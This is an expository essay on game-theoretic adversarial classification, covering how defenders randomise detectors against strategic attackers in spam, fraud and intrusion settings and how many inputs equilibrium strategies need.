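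An attacker who hits the target 100 times has a 36% chance of getting past the classifier, even though practically no ordinary user hits it that often. Dritsoula and colleagues call this somewhat counter-intuitive, but a 64% chance of detection already reduces the attacker's expected payoff from 100 to 23, the same as he gets from his other inputs. Flagging him more often would not help the defender further in equilibrium, and it would very slightly increase false alarms.

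The size of the attack also depends on how much the defender minds false alarms. In the three-input game, raising the false-alarm penalty from 4 to 6 leaves the attacker's payoff at 1. At 7 his payoff jumps to 2, and he stops using input 1. At 30 the defender flags nothing and the attacker sends only input 3, so both players use pure strategies. Dritsoula and colleagues found the same staircase pattern in their experiments and suggest that an attacker needs only a rough estimate of the defender's false-alarm penalty.

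### Why the defender gains nothing by leading

Now suppose the defender commits to a lottery and the attacker sees its probabilities. The attacker sends whichever input has the highest expected payoff, G. The defender then gets −G minus the loss from false alarms, so the best commitment minimizes G plus that loss.

The defender's Nash strategy solves the same problem. Dritsoula and colleagues analyse only the simultaneous game, but they prove that the defender's strategy in any Nash equilibrium solves this linear program:

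maximise z − μ·β, subject to the attacker's expected cost being at least z for every input.

Here β lists the probabilities of the threshold classifiers, which must add up to 1, and μ lists their false-alarm costs. The attacker's cost is a constant minus his payoff, so the largest z the constraints allow is that constant minus G. Apart from the constant, a defender who leads would maximise z − μ·β. Her best mixed commitment and her Nash strategy therefore solve the same program, and she gains nothing by going first. How the attacker breaks ties doesn't matter either, because all his best responses give him G and his choice among them doesn't affect false alarms.

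We can solve this program by trying different values of G. The cheapest way to hold the attacker to G is to flag each input just often enough that it pays him no more than G, which means with probability (R(v) − G)/c_d, or zero if that is negative. In the three-input game, this gives:

| Attacker's highest expected payoff, G | Detection probabilities | False-alarm cost | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
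| 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | −3 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 0.25 | 0.15 | −2.15 |
| 1 | 0, 0.25, 0.5 | 0.75 | −1.75 |
| 0 | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 | 2.25 | −2.25 |

Lowering G from 2 to 1 saves the defender 1 and adds 0.6 in false alarms. Lowering it from 1 to 0 saves another 1 but adds 1.5, mostly because the defender must start flagging the input most ordinary users send. The defender's best choice is therefore G = 1, which gives the same detection probabilities as the Nash equilibrium.

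A defender who can't randomise does worse by going first. The best single classifier to commit to flags only input 3. The attacker responds with input 2, and the defender gets −2 from the attack and −0.6 from false alarms, for a total of −2.6. Flagging input 2 as well would push the attacker down to input 1, but false alarms would then subtract 2.4, for a total of −3.4.

A more general explanation uses the minimax theorem. If the attacker were paid an amount equal to the defender's false-alarm costs, his best response to any classifier or lottery would stay the same, because he can't influence those costs. But the game would become zero-sum, so the theorem would apply. Dritsoula and colleagues use this argument to show that the defender gets the same payoff in every Nash equilibrium. They also point out that the attacker's payoff can differ between equilibria, because he doesn't receive this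 payment in the real game.

### Why the attacker does gain

If the attacker instead commits openly to his equilibrium mixture of 0.4, 0.45 and 0.15, the defender is indifferent about flagging inputs 2 and 3. If ties break in the attacker's favor, the defender flags neither, so the attacker goes undetected and earns an average reward of 0.4 × 1 + 0.45 × 2 + 0.15 × 3 = 1.75, compared with 1 at the Nash equilibrium.

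The defender still gets −1.75 when the attacker leads. In the Nash equilibrium, the defender loses 1 to the attacker and 0.75 to false alarms. When the attacker leads, there are no false alarms, and the defender loses the full 1.75 to the attacker. The attacker therefore gains the 0.75 that the defender would otherwise lose to false alarms.

In the simultaneous game, the defender can't stop flagging, because the attacker would then switch to input 3 and earn 3 every time. When the attacker moves first, his commitment rules out that switch, provided he can't break it. Few real attackers could make such a commitment believable.

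The attacker can earn 1.72 without relying on the tie if he commits to probabilities of 0.42, 0.44 and 0.14, because the defender then strictly prefers to flag nothing. He does have to randomise. If he commits to a single input, the defender flags it and he gets −3, −2 or −1, depending on the input.

| Who commits, and to what | Attacker's payoff | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (Nash equilibrium) | 1 | −1.75 |
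| Defender, to the best lottery | 1 | −1.75 |
| Defender, to the best single classifier | 2 | −2.6 |
| Attacker, to his equilibrium mixture, with ties in his favour | 1.75 | −1.75 |
| Attacker, to input 3 | −1 | 0.4 |

Letting the attacker move first can't hurt the defender in this model. Whatever the attacker commits to, the defender can still use the equilibrium lottery, which guarantees at least −1.75. In the game with 101 rewards, moving first raises the attacker's payoff from 23 to about 25.5, while the defender's stays at about −25.5.

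The advantage disappears if false alarms carry no penalty, because the defender then has no penalty to reduce. It also disappears if the penalty is so high that the defender flags nothing anyway, as in the three-input game when it is 30.

### When the attack costs the defender more than the attacker gains

An attack often does more damage than the attacker earns from it. Dritsoula and colleagues allow for this by letting the defender lose D(v) instead of R(v), and they state that the change has no strategic effect. That is correct for the simultaneous game, because the extra loss depends only on what the attacker sends and so doesn't affect which classifier is the defender's best response.

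Committing first can help the defender if the payoffs are different. Suppose the defender in the small example loses 10 from input 3 instead of 3, while the attacker still earns 3 from it. The Nash strategies stay the same. The attacker sends input 3 15% of the time, so the defender's payoff falls by 0.15 × 7, from −1.75 to −2.8. But a defender who commits first can flag input 3 slightly more than half the time. The attacker then strictly prefers the other two inputs, and the defender's payoff rises by about 1.05, to almost −1.75.

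So the finding that the defender does equally well moving first or second is less robust than the form of the Nash equilibrium. It holds if the defender's loss equals the attacker's whole payoff, including the detection term, or a fixed multiple of it. It can fail if some attacks are unusually destructive compared with what they earn the attacker, which I expect is common in practice.

A defender can also benefit from a change that the attacker doesn't know about. Dritsoula and colleagues simulate a network where the defender first looks only at how often a user visits a valuable server. The defender then adds a second feature, based on how many of the user's connections to other machines fail. The defender's payoff rises while the attacker is unaware of the new feature. Once he finds out, the defender loses most of that gain but still does better than with one feature. The temporary gain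 comes from the attacker's mistaken belief, so an openly announced commitment wouldn't produce it.

### Other payoffs and unknown attackers

The model assumes that the attacker keeps his reward even when caught, so it can't describe spam filtering, where a spammer earns nothing if the filter marks an email as spam and the user never sees it. Dritsoula and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They think the model fits fake news better, since a publisher has already collected readers and advertising money by the time anyone flags the story.

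The game also gives every detected attack the same penalty. A fine for tax fraud usually depends on the amount, so an auditor would face a different game. The result about reward thresholds relies on the penalty being equal. If some highly rewarding attacks carry a much heavier penalty, the defender may need to flag them less often than attacks with smaller rewards.

*Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (Roussillon and Loiseau, 2021) drops both assumptions. The attacker's payoff from an attack v is U_u(v) if it gets through and −U_d(v) if the defender catches it, and the two functions can be unrelated. The model also has m types of attacker, each with its own payoffs, and the defender knows only how likely each type is.

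The solution extends the search over G in the table above. The defender chooses a limit G_i on the expected payoff of each type i. To hold type i to that limit, the defender must flag v with probability at least

(U_u,i(v) − G_i) / (U_u,i(v) + U_d,i(v)),

assuming that being caught is worse for the attacker than getting through. The defender calculates this for every type and uses the largest result, or zero if they are all negative. The whole defence therefore comes down to m numbers, however many inputs there are. With one type and the payoffs of the earlier game, the formula becomes (R(v) − G)/c_d again.

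The thresholds now apply to the detection probability. The defender draws a number t uniformly between 0 and 1 and flags every input whose calculated detection probability is at least t. For example, the defender flags an input with a detection probability of 0.3 when t is 0.3 or less, which happens 30% of the time.

The false-alarm term still doesn't depend on what the attacker sends, so the defender's Nash strategy maximises the defender's guaranteed payoff. Roussillon and Loiseau note that the defender's strategy in a Stackelberg equilibrium would do the same. The defender therefore gains nothing by moving first in this game either, even without knowing which type of attacker to expect.

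Roussillon and Loiseau illustrate the method with 284,807 card payments that European cardholders made in September 2013, of which 0.172% were fraudulent. They replace the real fraudsters with one strategic attacker, who earns the amount of the payment if it goes through and nothing if the bank blocks it. Blocking a genuine payment costs the bank a fixed fraction of its amount. When that fraction is 0.6%, the bank flags a €700 payment about 90% of the time, which leaves the attacker an expected gain of roughly €70. When it is 7.4%, the bank flags the same payment only about 10% of the time, and the expected gain rises to roughly €630. A real bank would use more than the payment amount to detect fraud.

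Another experiment again uses 101 inputs but adds a second type of attacker with the opposite preferences, so that the first type wants high-numbered inputs and the second wants low-numbered ones. Ordinary users mostly send inputs around number 20. When the two types are equally common, the first can use more rewarding inputs than when he was the only type, because the defender has less reason to look for him. When the second type makes up only 5% of attackers, he is the one who benefits from being rare. The second type is also generally better off than the first, because ordinary users often send many of the inputs he likes best.

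Roussillon and Loiseau estimate the m limits from labelled examples, so the defender doesn't need to know the distribution of ordinary inputs in advance. In random games with four types of attacker and 524,288 possible inputs, 100 examples were enough for a nearly optimal defence. They also study a defender who learns from a stream of users and updates the detection probabilities after each one. Here they switch to the Stackelberg assumption, in which every attacker sees the current probabilities and sends a single input that is a best response to them.

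## Why an attacker who moves second needs only one or two points

An attacker who knows the defender's detection probabilities can work out what each input is worth to him on average. Write g(v) for what input v is worth. If he sends v with probability y(v), his expected payoff is

y(1)g(1) + y(2)g(2) + … + y(n)g(n).

The attacker's expected payoff is a weighted average of the g(v), with his probabilities as the weights, so it can't exceed the largest g(v). Sending the best input every time therefore earns him at least as much as any mixture. Game theorists routinely rely on this; for example, *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) assumes, without loss of generality, that the follower answers the leader's mixed strategy with a pure one.

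The defender may still have to spread detection effort over many inputs. *Discovering Imperfectly Observable Adversarial Actions using Anomaly Detection* (2020) describes a detector with a cap on false alarms instead of a penalty for them. An attack earns its reward only if the detector misses it. As in Roussillon and Loiseau's game, the defender flags each input just often enough to hold the attacker to a chosen expected payoff, here the lowest the cap allows. If that payoff is 1, for example, inputs with rewards of 1, 2, 4 and 10 need detection probabilities of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9.

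All four inputs in this example now give the attacker a payoff of exactly 1, so he can pick any one and always use it. The same is true of the 78 inputs he mixes over in the threshold game, once he has seen the defender's lottery.

One input is enough only if the attacker can choose any distribution. In *On the Foundations of Adversarial Single-Class Classification*, El-Yaniv and Nisenson (2010) worked out the case where the attacker's choice of distribution is restricted.

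### A detector that knows only normal behaviour

In single-class classification, the defender has examples of normal behaviour but none of attacks. A company might know how an employee types, for instance, and want to notice when somebody else is at the keyboard. Let P be the distribution of normal inputs, which the defender knows exactly. The defender picks a detection probability r(i) for each input i, with a cap of δ on the false-alarm rate:

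p_1 r(1) + p_2 r(2) + … + p_N r(N) ≤ δ.

The attacker sees r, picks a distribution Q, and draws his input at random from Q. The defender catches him with probability q_1 r(1) + … + q_N r(N). The defender, who is the leader, wants to maximize this probability and the attacker wants to minimize it, so the game is zero-sum.

If Q can be anything, the attacker always sends the input least likely to be flagged. A deterministic rule must leave at least one input unflagged to stay within the false-alarm cap, so the attacker sends that input and the rule catches no attacks. The best randomised rule flags every input with probability δ, and so catches a share δ of attacks. No rule can guarantee more, because the lowest detection probability can't exceed the average over normal inputs, which the cap limits to δ. A defender who tolerates 5% false alarms therefore misses 95% of attacks, even with the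 best rule.

El-Yaniv and Nisenson conclude that the problem makes sense only if something limits the attacker. They require Q to be at least a distance Λ from normal behaviour, and their main measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(Q‖P) = q_1 log₂(q_1/p_1) + … + q_N log₂(q_N/p_N),

in bits. It is zero when Q equals P. If the attacker always sends one input whose normal probability is p, it is log₂(1/p), which is large for rare inputs. The order of the two distributions matters. D(P‖Q) grows without limit as Q neglects any single normal input, so a minimum on it would hardly restrict the attacker.

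The constraint describes an intruder who can't spy on the user. If he could, he would send the user's most common input and get past most single-class detectors every time, because they flag the rarest inputs until they reach the cap on false alarms. When the attacker's distribution must differ from the user's by a minimum KL divergence, flagging the rarest inputs is the best deterministic rule, but the defender can often do better by randomising.

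### An example with three inputs

Suppose normal inputs follow P = (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), so inputs 1 and 2 are rare and input 3 is common. The cap on false alarms is 10%, and the attack must be at least 1 bit from P. An attacker who always sends the same rare input meets this requirement, because his attack is log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits from P. He can't always send the common input, because that attack is only 0.32 bits from P.

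A deterministic rule can flag only one of the two rare inputs, because that uses up the whole cap. The attacker then sends the other input, and the defender misses every attack, compared with 90% of attacks under the biased coin.

Now suppose the defender flags each rare input with probability 0.5 and never flags the common one, a rule written as (0.5, 0.5, 0). Its false-alarm rate is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 10%. The defender can implement it by tossing a fair coin to decide which rare input to flag. This amounts to choosing at random between two deterministic classifiers, either of which the attacker would always evade if he knew it was in use.

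The attacker would like to send only the common input, but that is too close to normal. He has to add just enough of a rare input to reach 1 bit. If he sends one rare input with probability q and the common one the rest of the time, he needs

q log₂(q/0.1) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/0.8) = 1,

which gives q ≈ 0.556. The defender flags that rare input half the time and so catches 27.8% of attacks and misses about 72%.

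Using both rare inputs would be worse for the attacker. If he split his attacks equally between them, he would have to send rare inputs 74.7% of the time to reach 1 bit, and the defender would catch 37.4% of attacks. Using only one rare input departs more sharply from normal behaviour, so he can reach 1 bit while sending rare inputs less often.

### Why two inputs are enough

El-Yaniv and Nisenson call a rule vulnerable if one of its least-flagged inputs is, on its own, at least Λ from normal. The attacker can then send only that input, and the defender does no better than with the biased coin. They prove that if the rule isn't vulnerable, every optimal attack uses at most two inputs. They first proved this for KL divergence in *Optimal Single-Class Classification Strategies* (2006), then extended it in a later paper to a family of distances that includes squared Euclidean distance.

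They use Lagrange multipliers, but a shorter argument gives the same result:

1. An optimal attack is exactly Λ from normal. The least-flagged inputs are all too ordinary to use alone, and so is any mixture of them, because the distance is convex. The attacker must therefore put some weight on inputs that the defender flags more often. If he had distance to spare, he could move a little of that weight to a least-flagged input and lower his chance of detection.
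2. Suppose an attack uses three or more inputs. The attacker can shift probability among three of them without changing either the total or his chance of detection, because he has three amounts to choose and only two conditions to meet. He can also make the opposite shift.
3. The distance is strictly convex, which means that it curves upwards along any straight line. At least one of the two shifts therefore takes him further from normal.
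4. He now has distance to spare, so by the first step he can lower his chance of detection. The attack with three inputs was not optimal.

With only two inputs, he has two amounts to choose and two conditions to meet, so no such shift exists.

In the example, the attacker starts with (0.3735, 0.3735, 0.253), which is 1 bit from normal. Moving all the weight on input 2 to input 1 raises the distance to about 1.75 bits but leaves the chance of detection at 37.4%, since the defender flags both inputs equally often. The attacker can then use up the spare 0.75 bits by moving weight from input 1 to the common input. This brings him to (0.556, 0, 0.444) and lowers the chance of detection to 27.8%.

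The result can also be shown on a triangle that represents all the distributions over three inputs. Each corner is a single input, each side contains the mixtures of two, and the interior contains the mixtures of all three. The distributions too close to P form a convex region, which in this example covers the corner for the common input. The attacker can choose any point outside this region. Attacks with the same chance of detection lie on a straight line, and a line through a point outside a convex region can't enter the region in both directions. From any allowed point in the interior, the attacker can therefore follow the line one way to a side of the triangle without entering the region. His two best attacks are the points where the region's boundary crosses the two sides that meet at the common input's corner.

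This is a special case of a known result in optimisation. Kuno and Shiguro (2007), in *A Polynomial-Space Finite Algorithm for Solving a Class of Reverse Convex Programs*, consider a linear objective on a polyhedron with a convex region removed. If this removes the original optimum, all the new optima lie on the boundary of the removed region, and at least one lies on an edge of the polyhedron. The general problem is NP-hard, and a polyhedron can have an enormous number of corners and edges. The attacker's problem is easy because the set of distributions over N inputs has only one edge for each pair of inputs, or 1,225 edges for 50 inputs.

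The attacker needs at most two inputs because the attack has only one constraint. If the attack also had to earn a minimum average reward, the edges of the polyhedron could mix three inputs, and each further linear requirement could add another. So a real attacker who has to meet several such requirements may need more than two inputs, even if he sees the defender's rule.

### How the defender finds the best rule

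The defender has to guard against every distribution at least Λ from normal, and there are infinitely many. The two-input result reduces them to a finite list. El-Yaniv and Nisenson first show that the defender can treat equally common inputs alike and need never flag a common input more often than a rare one. So the defender groups the inputs into K sets S_1, …, S_K, from rarest to most common, and picks one detection probability for each. Writing P(S_i) for the total normal probability of a set, the best rule solves this linear program:

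maximise z, subject to

- r_1 P(S_1) + … + r_K P(S_K) = δ;
- 1 ≥ r_1 ≥ r_2 ≥ … ≥ r_K ≥ 0;
- r_w ≥ z, where S_w is the most common set whose inputs are far enough from normal to use alone;
- q r_l + (1 − q) r_h ≥ z for each pair made up of a set l whose inputs the attacker could use alone and a set h whose inputs he couldn't.

Here z is the share of attacks that the defender is sure to catch. Each pair has its own q, the weight on the rarer input that puts the attack exactly Λ from normal. If some set is exactly Λ from normal by itself, its detection probability must also be at least z. These conditions add at most K²/4 constraints, or 625 if 50 inputs all have different probabilities.

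The three-input example has two sets, so the defender chooses r_1 for the rare inputs and r_2 for the common one. The cap requires 0.2 r_1 + 0.8 r_2 = 0.1, and the only two-input attack adds the constraint 0.556 r_1 + 0.444 r_2 ≥ z. Lowering r_2 by 0.01 lets the defender raise r_1 by 0.04, and the two changes together catch about 1.8 percentage points more attacks. The defender keeps doing this until r_2 reaches zero, which gives the rule (0.5, 0.5, 0) and z = 0.278.

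A defender could instead fix the share of attacks it must catch, then minimise false alarms. For example, a second spam filter might check the messages a first one has passed, with a limit on how much new spam it lets through. El-Yaniv and Nisenson prove that, under mild conditions, the two problems have the same optimal rules, so the attacker again needs at most two inputs against a rule that isn't vulnerable.

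### How much randomising helps

El-Yaniv and Nisenson compared the best deterministic and randomised rules on games with 50 inputs and a 5% cap on false alarms. For each value of Λ they tested, up to 12.5 bits, they generated 50 distributions of normal data from each of two families, one arbitrary and one bell-shaped. Neither kind of rule worked well when Λ was small. The randomised rule missed significantly fewer attacks over a wide middle range of Λ, but this advantage disappeared once Λ was large enough.

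The three-input example suggests why. If the cap were 20% instead of 10%, the defender could flag both rare inputs every time and catch 55.6% of attacks. The linear program gives the same rule, so randomising would not catch more. A large Λ has a similar effect, because the attacker must then rely on inputs so rare that the defender can flag them all without exceeding the cap.

Lisý and colleagues (2014), in *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification*, found a similar benefit in a different model, where the defender chooses randomly among the settings of a network intrusion detector. Under both Nash and Stackelberg assumptions, this randomisation forced a rational attacker to use less efficient attacks and substantially reduced the defender's expected cost.

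The best randomised strategy sometimes does no better than the biased coin. In one of El-Yaniv and Nisenson's examples, 16 inputs each have a normal probability of 0.05 and a seventeenth has 0.2. With Λ = 3 bits and a 20% cap, the linear program returns the coin. At Λ = 3.2 it also has other solutions, but none catches more attacks. Changing the cap to values from 0.1% to 99.9% didn't seem to matter. The example is meant to show how hard it is to tell in advance whether another strategy can beat the coin.

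With only two sets of inputs, we can tell whether a rule can beat the coin by comparing how often the attacker and ordinary users send rare inputs. Ordinary users here send one of the 16 rarer inputs 80% of the time. An attacker at 3 bits needs to send one only about 75% of the time, so flagging those inputs catches fewer attacks per false alarm than tossing the coin. Flagging the common seventeenth input more often doesn't help, because he can then send a rarer input every time. At 3.2 bits he needs exactly 80%, and every rule that flags the rarer inputs at least as often as the common one does as well as the coin. At 3.5 bits he needs about 87%, and the defender can catch 21.7% of attacks instead of 20%. The size of the cap doesn't affect the comparison. In the three-input example, the best rule clearly beats the coin because the attacker has to send a rare input 55.6% of the time, while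 ordinary users do so only 20% of the time.

All of this assumes the defender knows Λ. El-Yaniv and Nisenson admit that a defender with no examples of attacks doesn't know it, but they think it can sometimes be measured. For instance, the defender of a biometric system might establish that 99.9% of people differ from any given user by at least 10 bits.

Overestimating Λ can reduce the share of attacks the defender catches. With the rule (0.5, 0.5, 0), the defender catches more than 14% of attacks as long as the attacker has to stay more than 0.32 bits from normal. If the attacker can get closer, the common input alone becomes a legal attack, and the defender catches nothing, whereas the biased coin would still catch 10%.

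### When the attacker can't see the rule

Now suppose the defender and attacker choose without seeing each other's choice. The table shows the share of attacks the defender catches in the three-input example. Attacks A and B each use the common input and one rare input, and attack C uses all three.

| | A: (0.556, 0, 0.444) | B: (0, 0.556, 0.444) | C: (0.3735, 0.3735, 0.253) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag input 1 | 55.6% | 0% | 37.4% |
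| Flag input 2 | 0% | 55.6% | 37.4% |
| Toss a fair coin between the two | 27.8% | 27.8% | 37.4% |

An attacker who sees the coin-tossing rule in the last row can use A every time. If he can't see it and the defender comes to expect A, the defender will always flag input 1 and catch 55.6% of attacks. So the attacker has to toss his own coin to choose between A and B. The defender then catches 27.8% of attacks whichever rare input it flags. Neither player can gain by switching, so the two coin tosses form a Nash equilibrium. Perdomo and Singer (2019), in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, likewise found that an attacker needs to randomise when the defender has several image classifiers to choose from.

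The defender catches the same 27.8% as before, but over many attacks the attacker uses all three inputs, with average probabilities of 0.278, 0.278 and 0.444. That average is only 0.444 bits from normal, which is too close for him to use it as a single attack. The coin toss is allowed because the constraint applies to A and B separately. We might think of them as two programs that each have to behave abnormally to work, with the attacker tossing a coin to decide which one to run.

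The difference matters if the attacker moves first and the defender sees his distribution Q. El-Yaniv and Nisenson compare the defender to an investor with a budget of δ, who spends p_i to flag input i and gets back q_i. The defender's best plan is to flag the inputs with the highest ratio q_i/p_i first. Against A, the defender flags input 1 and catches 55.6%. The attacker's best single distribution is C, which gives the two rare inputs the same ratio when the budget covers only one of them. The defender then catches 37.4%, but the attacker needs three inputs in a single attack.

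The attacker could get back to 27.8% by committing to the coin toss between A and B, if the defender sees the odds but not the result. The minimax theorem guarantees this when both players can randomize over their choices. It doesn't cover a commitment to a single Q, because the set of legal distributions contains A and B but not their average, and so isn't convex.

Randomising protects the attacker only because the defender judges each input separately. A defender who saw several inputs from the same attack before deciding would soon know which rare input the attacker was using. *Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games* (2019) analyses a game of this kind, in which the defender tests n independent samples from a distribution the attacker chooses, and each distribution carries its own penalty for the attacker. The attacker may still randomise over distributions at the Nash equilibrium.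 As n grows, the defender's miss rate falls exponentially, at a rate no faster than if the attacker always used the distribution with the lowest penalty.

The number of inputs the attacker needs changes even more if we remove the distance constraint. El-Yaniv and Nisenson point out that limiting what the attacker knows doesn't change the best miss rate the defender can guarantee, which is 1 − δ. If the attacker has seen that the defender flags inputs by tossing a biased coin, he needs only one input. If neither player sees the other's choice, he can't let any input give the defender more caught attacks per false alarm than the rest, so q_i/p_i has to be the same for every i. That is possible only if Q equals P. With 50 possible inputs, he goes from using one to using all 50 in the same proportions as ordinary users, and the defender catches the same share δ of attacks in both cases.

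## How many points an equilibrium strategy needs

When neither side sees the other's choice, the attacker has to randomize over inputs well enough that the defender can't exploit him. The number of inputs he needs depends partly on how many classifiers the defender could switch to.

### No more inputs than classifiers

Suppose a company has two spam filters and picks one at random to run each day. A spammer can send any of five messages. The table shows what each message earns him, and the company loses the same amount.

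| | Message 1 | Message 2 | Message 3 | Message 4 | Message 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A runs | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Filter B runs | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

If the spammer sends message 2 two thirds of the time and message 5 one third of the time, he earns 10/3 on average whichever filter runs. If the company runs filter A with probability 4/9, the five messages earn him 2.67, 3.33, 3, 3.22 and 3.33, so he can earn at most 10/3. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone, so these two strategies are the equilibrium.

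Two messages are enough because there are two filters. Shapley and Snow proved in 1950 that in a zero-sum game with m choices on one side and n on the other, both players have optimal strategies that use at most min(m, n) choices. Here, each message can be drawn as a point whose coordinates are its earnings against filter A and filter B. The spammer's mixtures fill the polygon around these points. His best mixture must lie on the boundary, because for any point inside, another mixture earns more against both filters. Every boundary point lies on an edge, so it is a mixture of at most two messages. With k filters, the points have k coordinates, and every boundary point is a mixture of at most k messages.

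An attacker facing k deterministic classifiers needs at most k inputs for an optimal attack, even if he has millions to choose from. For example, if a bank switches at random between three fraud detectors, the attacker needs no more than three kinds of payment.

The bound also applies to the defender's lottery. With ten yes-or-no features, some optimal lottery uses at most 1,024 of the 2^1024 classifiers. The bound also holds in the detection game of Dritsoula and colleagues, which isn't zero-sum but has the same best responses as a zero-sum game.

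### Why the two supports usually have the same size

In the spam example, the spammer uses two messages and the company uses two filters. In finite games, the two numbers are normally equal. A two-player game is nondegenerate if a mixed strategy with *k* choices in its support never has more than *k* pure best responses. Suppose that in an equilibrium of such a game the attacker mixes over *a* inputs and the defender over *d* classifiers. All *d* classifiers are best responses to the attacker's mix of *a* inputs, so *d* ≤ *a*. By the same reasoning *a* ≤ *d*, so *a* = *d*. This holds whether or not the game is zero-sum.

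*The value of random zero-sum games* (Cosson and Massoulié, 2026) gives a version for payoff tables whose entries are independent draws from a normal distribution. With probability one, such a game has a single equilibrium, and both players' supports have the same size. Deleting the unused rows and columns therefore leaves a square table, M. The value of the game is 1 divided by the sum of the entries of M's inverse, and the players' probabilities are the row sums and column sums of that inverse, multiplied by the value.

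In the spam example, M has rows (5, 0) and (2, 6), and its inverse has rows (1/5, 0) and (−1/15, 1/6). The entries of the inverse add up to 0.3, so the value is 1/0.3 = 10/3. Multiplying the inverse's row sums, 0.2 and 0.1, by this value gives the spammer's probabilities, 2/3 and 1/3. Multiplying its column sums, 2/15 and 1/6, by the same value gives the company's, 4/9 and 5/9.

The attacker's and defender's supports can be the same size, whether large or small. In the detection game with 101 rewards, the attacker used 78 inputs and the defender used 78 classifiers, counting the one that flags nothing. In the simultaneous version of El-Yaniv and Nisenson's game, each side tossed a coin to choose between two options.

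A defender can still use more classifiers than the attacker uses inputs if the game has built-in ties. The detection game has many such ties once every classifier is available. In the 101-reward game, the threshold lottery flags each of 77 inputs only some of the time. If the defender instead flags each one independently, keeping its detection probability the same, the lottery contains 2^77 classifiers, or about 150 billion trillion. The attacker still mixes over 78 inputs, and the extra classifiers do not protect the defender any better.

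### When only a few averages matter

When both players have infinitely many choices, counting choices doesn't limit the number of points an equilibrium strategy needs. *Separable and Low-Rank Continuous Games* (Stein, Ozdaglar and Parrilo, 2018) shows that every separable game still has an equilibrium with finite supports. A game is separable if each payoff is a finite sum of products, and each factor in a product is a continuous function of one player's choice.

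Suppose a message affects the defender's payoff only through its number of links and its number of capital letters, each multiplied by a weight that depends on the filter. The defender's expected payoff depends only on the average number of links and the average number of capitals in the attacker's mixture. An attacker might mix over thousands of messages that average 4 links and 30 capitals. By Carathéodory's theorem, any weighted average of points in a plane is also a weighted average of at most three of those points. The attacker can therefore get the same two averages by mixing over at most three of his messages.

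The new mixture is still part of an equilibrium. The defender's payoffs haven't changed, so its strategy is still a best response. The attacker's three messages were all best responses already, so he loses nothing. If m averages matter instead of two, he needs at most m + 1 messages.

The bound on the number of inputs the attacker needs therefore depends on the defender's payoff, not the attacker's. In one of Stein and colleagues' examples, the players choose numbers x and y between −1 and 1, and the payoffs contain powers of each up to the third. With a bound based only on those powers, each player needs at most five values. But the second player's payoff depends on x only through x², so the first player needs at most two. The first player's payoff depends on y, y² and y³, so the second player needs at most four.

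Lipton, Markakis and Mehta had already proved a similar bound for finite games in *Playing Large Games using Simple Strategies*. The attacker needs at most one more input than the rank of the defender's payoff table, which is the number of linearly independent rows. A low rank means the classifiers differ in only a few ways. In the threshold game, every cutoff flags a different set of inputs, so the rank is about as large as the number of cutoffs and the bound doesn't help.

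The theory of separable games doesn't cover a filter that flags messages scoring above a cutoff if the cutoff can be any number, because the payoff jumps there. Even continuous payoffs don't guarantee an equilibrium with finite supports. Stein and colleagues cite a zero-sum game constructed by Gross in which the only equilibrium has both players use the Cantor measure, a distribution over infinitely many points, none of which has positive probability by itself. Adam, Horčík and colleagues (2020) prove in *Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games* that finite supports are enough for an approximate equilibrium in a continuous zero-sum game. For any ε > 0, there is a pair of finite mixtures from which neither player can gain more than ε by switching.

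Infinite games can also have supports of different sizes without any accidental tie. In one of Adam and colleagues' examples, both players again choose numbers between −1 and 1, and the first player receives

5xy − 2x² − 2xy² − y

from the second. In equilibrium the first player always chooses 0.2, while the second chooses 1 with probability 0.78 and −1 with probability 0.22. Against x = 0.2 the payoff is −0.08 − 0.4y², which is lowest at both ends of the range. Against the second player's mixture, y averages 0.56 and y² is always 1, so the payoff is 0.8x − 2x² − 0.56, which is highest at x = 0.2. The first player has no use for randomising because the payoff is concave in x. Playing the average of two numbers earns more than tossing a coin between them.

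### Two points against a smooth rule

A classical problem in statistics has the same imbalance and most closely resembles a few attack points facing a widespread defence. A statistician wants to estimate a number θ, known to lie between −m and m, from one observation y, which equals θ plus standard normal noise. The loss is the squared error. An opponent, traditionally called nature, chooses θ to make the expected loss as large as possible. Nature's optimal mixed strategy is called the least favourable distribution. It is the distribution of θ that maximises the expected loss of the best estimator against it.

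Dytso, Goldenbaum and colleagues (2022) trace the history of the problem in *A Dimensionality Reduction Method for Finding Least Favorable Priors*. Ghosh proved in 1964 that nature needs only finitely many values of θ. In 1981 Casella and Strawderman worked out exactly how small m must be for two values to be enough. In that case, nature plays −m and m with equal probability.

The statistician's best reply follows from Bayes' rule. After seeing y, the probability that θ equals m is e^(my) / (e^(my) + e^(−my)), so the best estimate is

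m × (e^(my) − e^(−my)) / (e^(my) + e^(−my)) = m tanh(my).

This rule is a smooth curve that rises from −m to m. With m = 1, an observation of 0.5 gives an estimate of 0.46, and an observation of 2 gives 0.96. It gives a different estimate for every observation, even though θ takes only two values.

For m = 1, the expected squared error of this rule is 0.45 if θ is at either end of the range and 0.39 if θ is 0, so nature gains nothing by moving to the middle. The best rule that multiplies y by a constant has an error of 0.5 at the ends. For m = 1.5, the two-point solution is no longer an equilibrium. The rule 1.5 tanh(1.5y) has an error of 0.44 at the ends but 1.22 at 0, because its estimates are too close to one end or the other. Nature would switch to 0, so the least favourable distribution needs at least one more point.

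The support is finite because nature uses only the values of θ that maximize the statistician's expected error. With normal noise, this error is an analytic function of θ, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. An analytic function that reaches its maximum at infinitely many points of a bounded interval must be constant. The error isn't constant, so it reaches its maximum at finitely many points. Kempthorne (1987) extended the argument to other problems with a bounded range and an analytic expected error.

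The statistician uses one deterministic rule, so his estimates vary only with the observations. He has no need to randomise because squared error is convex, which means the average of two estimates does at least as well as a coin toss between them. Nature's two points are values of θ, and the noise turns them into every possible observation. Similarly, an attacker who alternates between two settings of a program could produce an enormous variety of network traffic.

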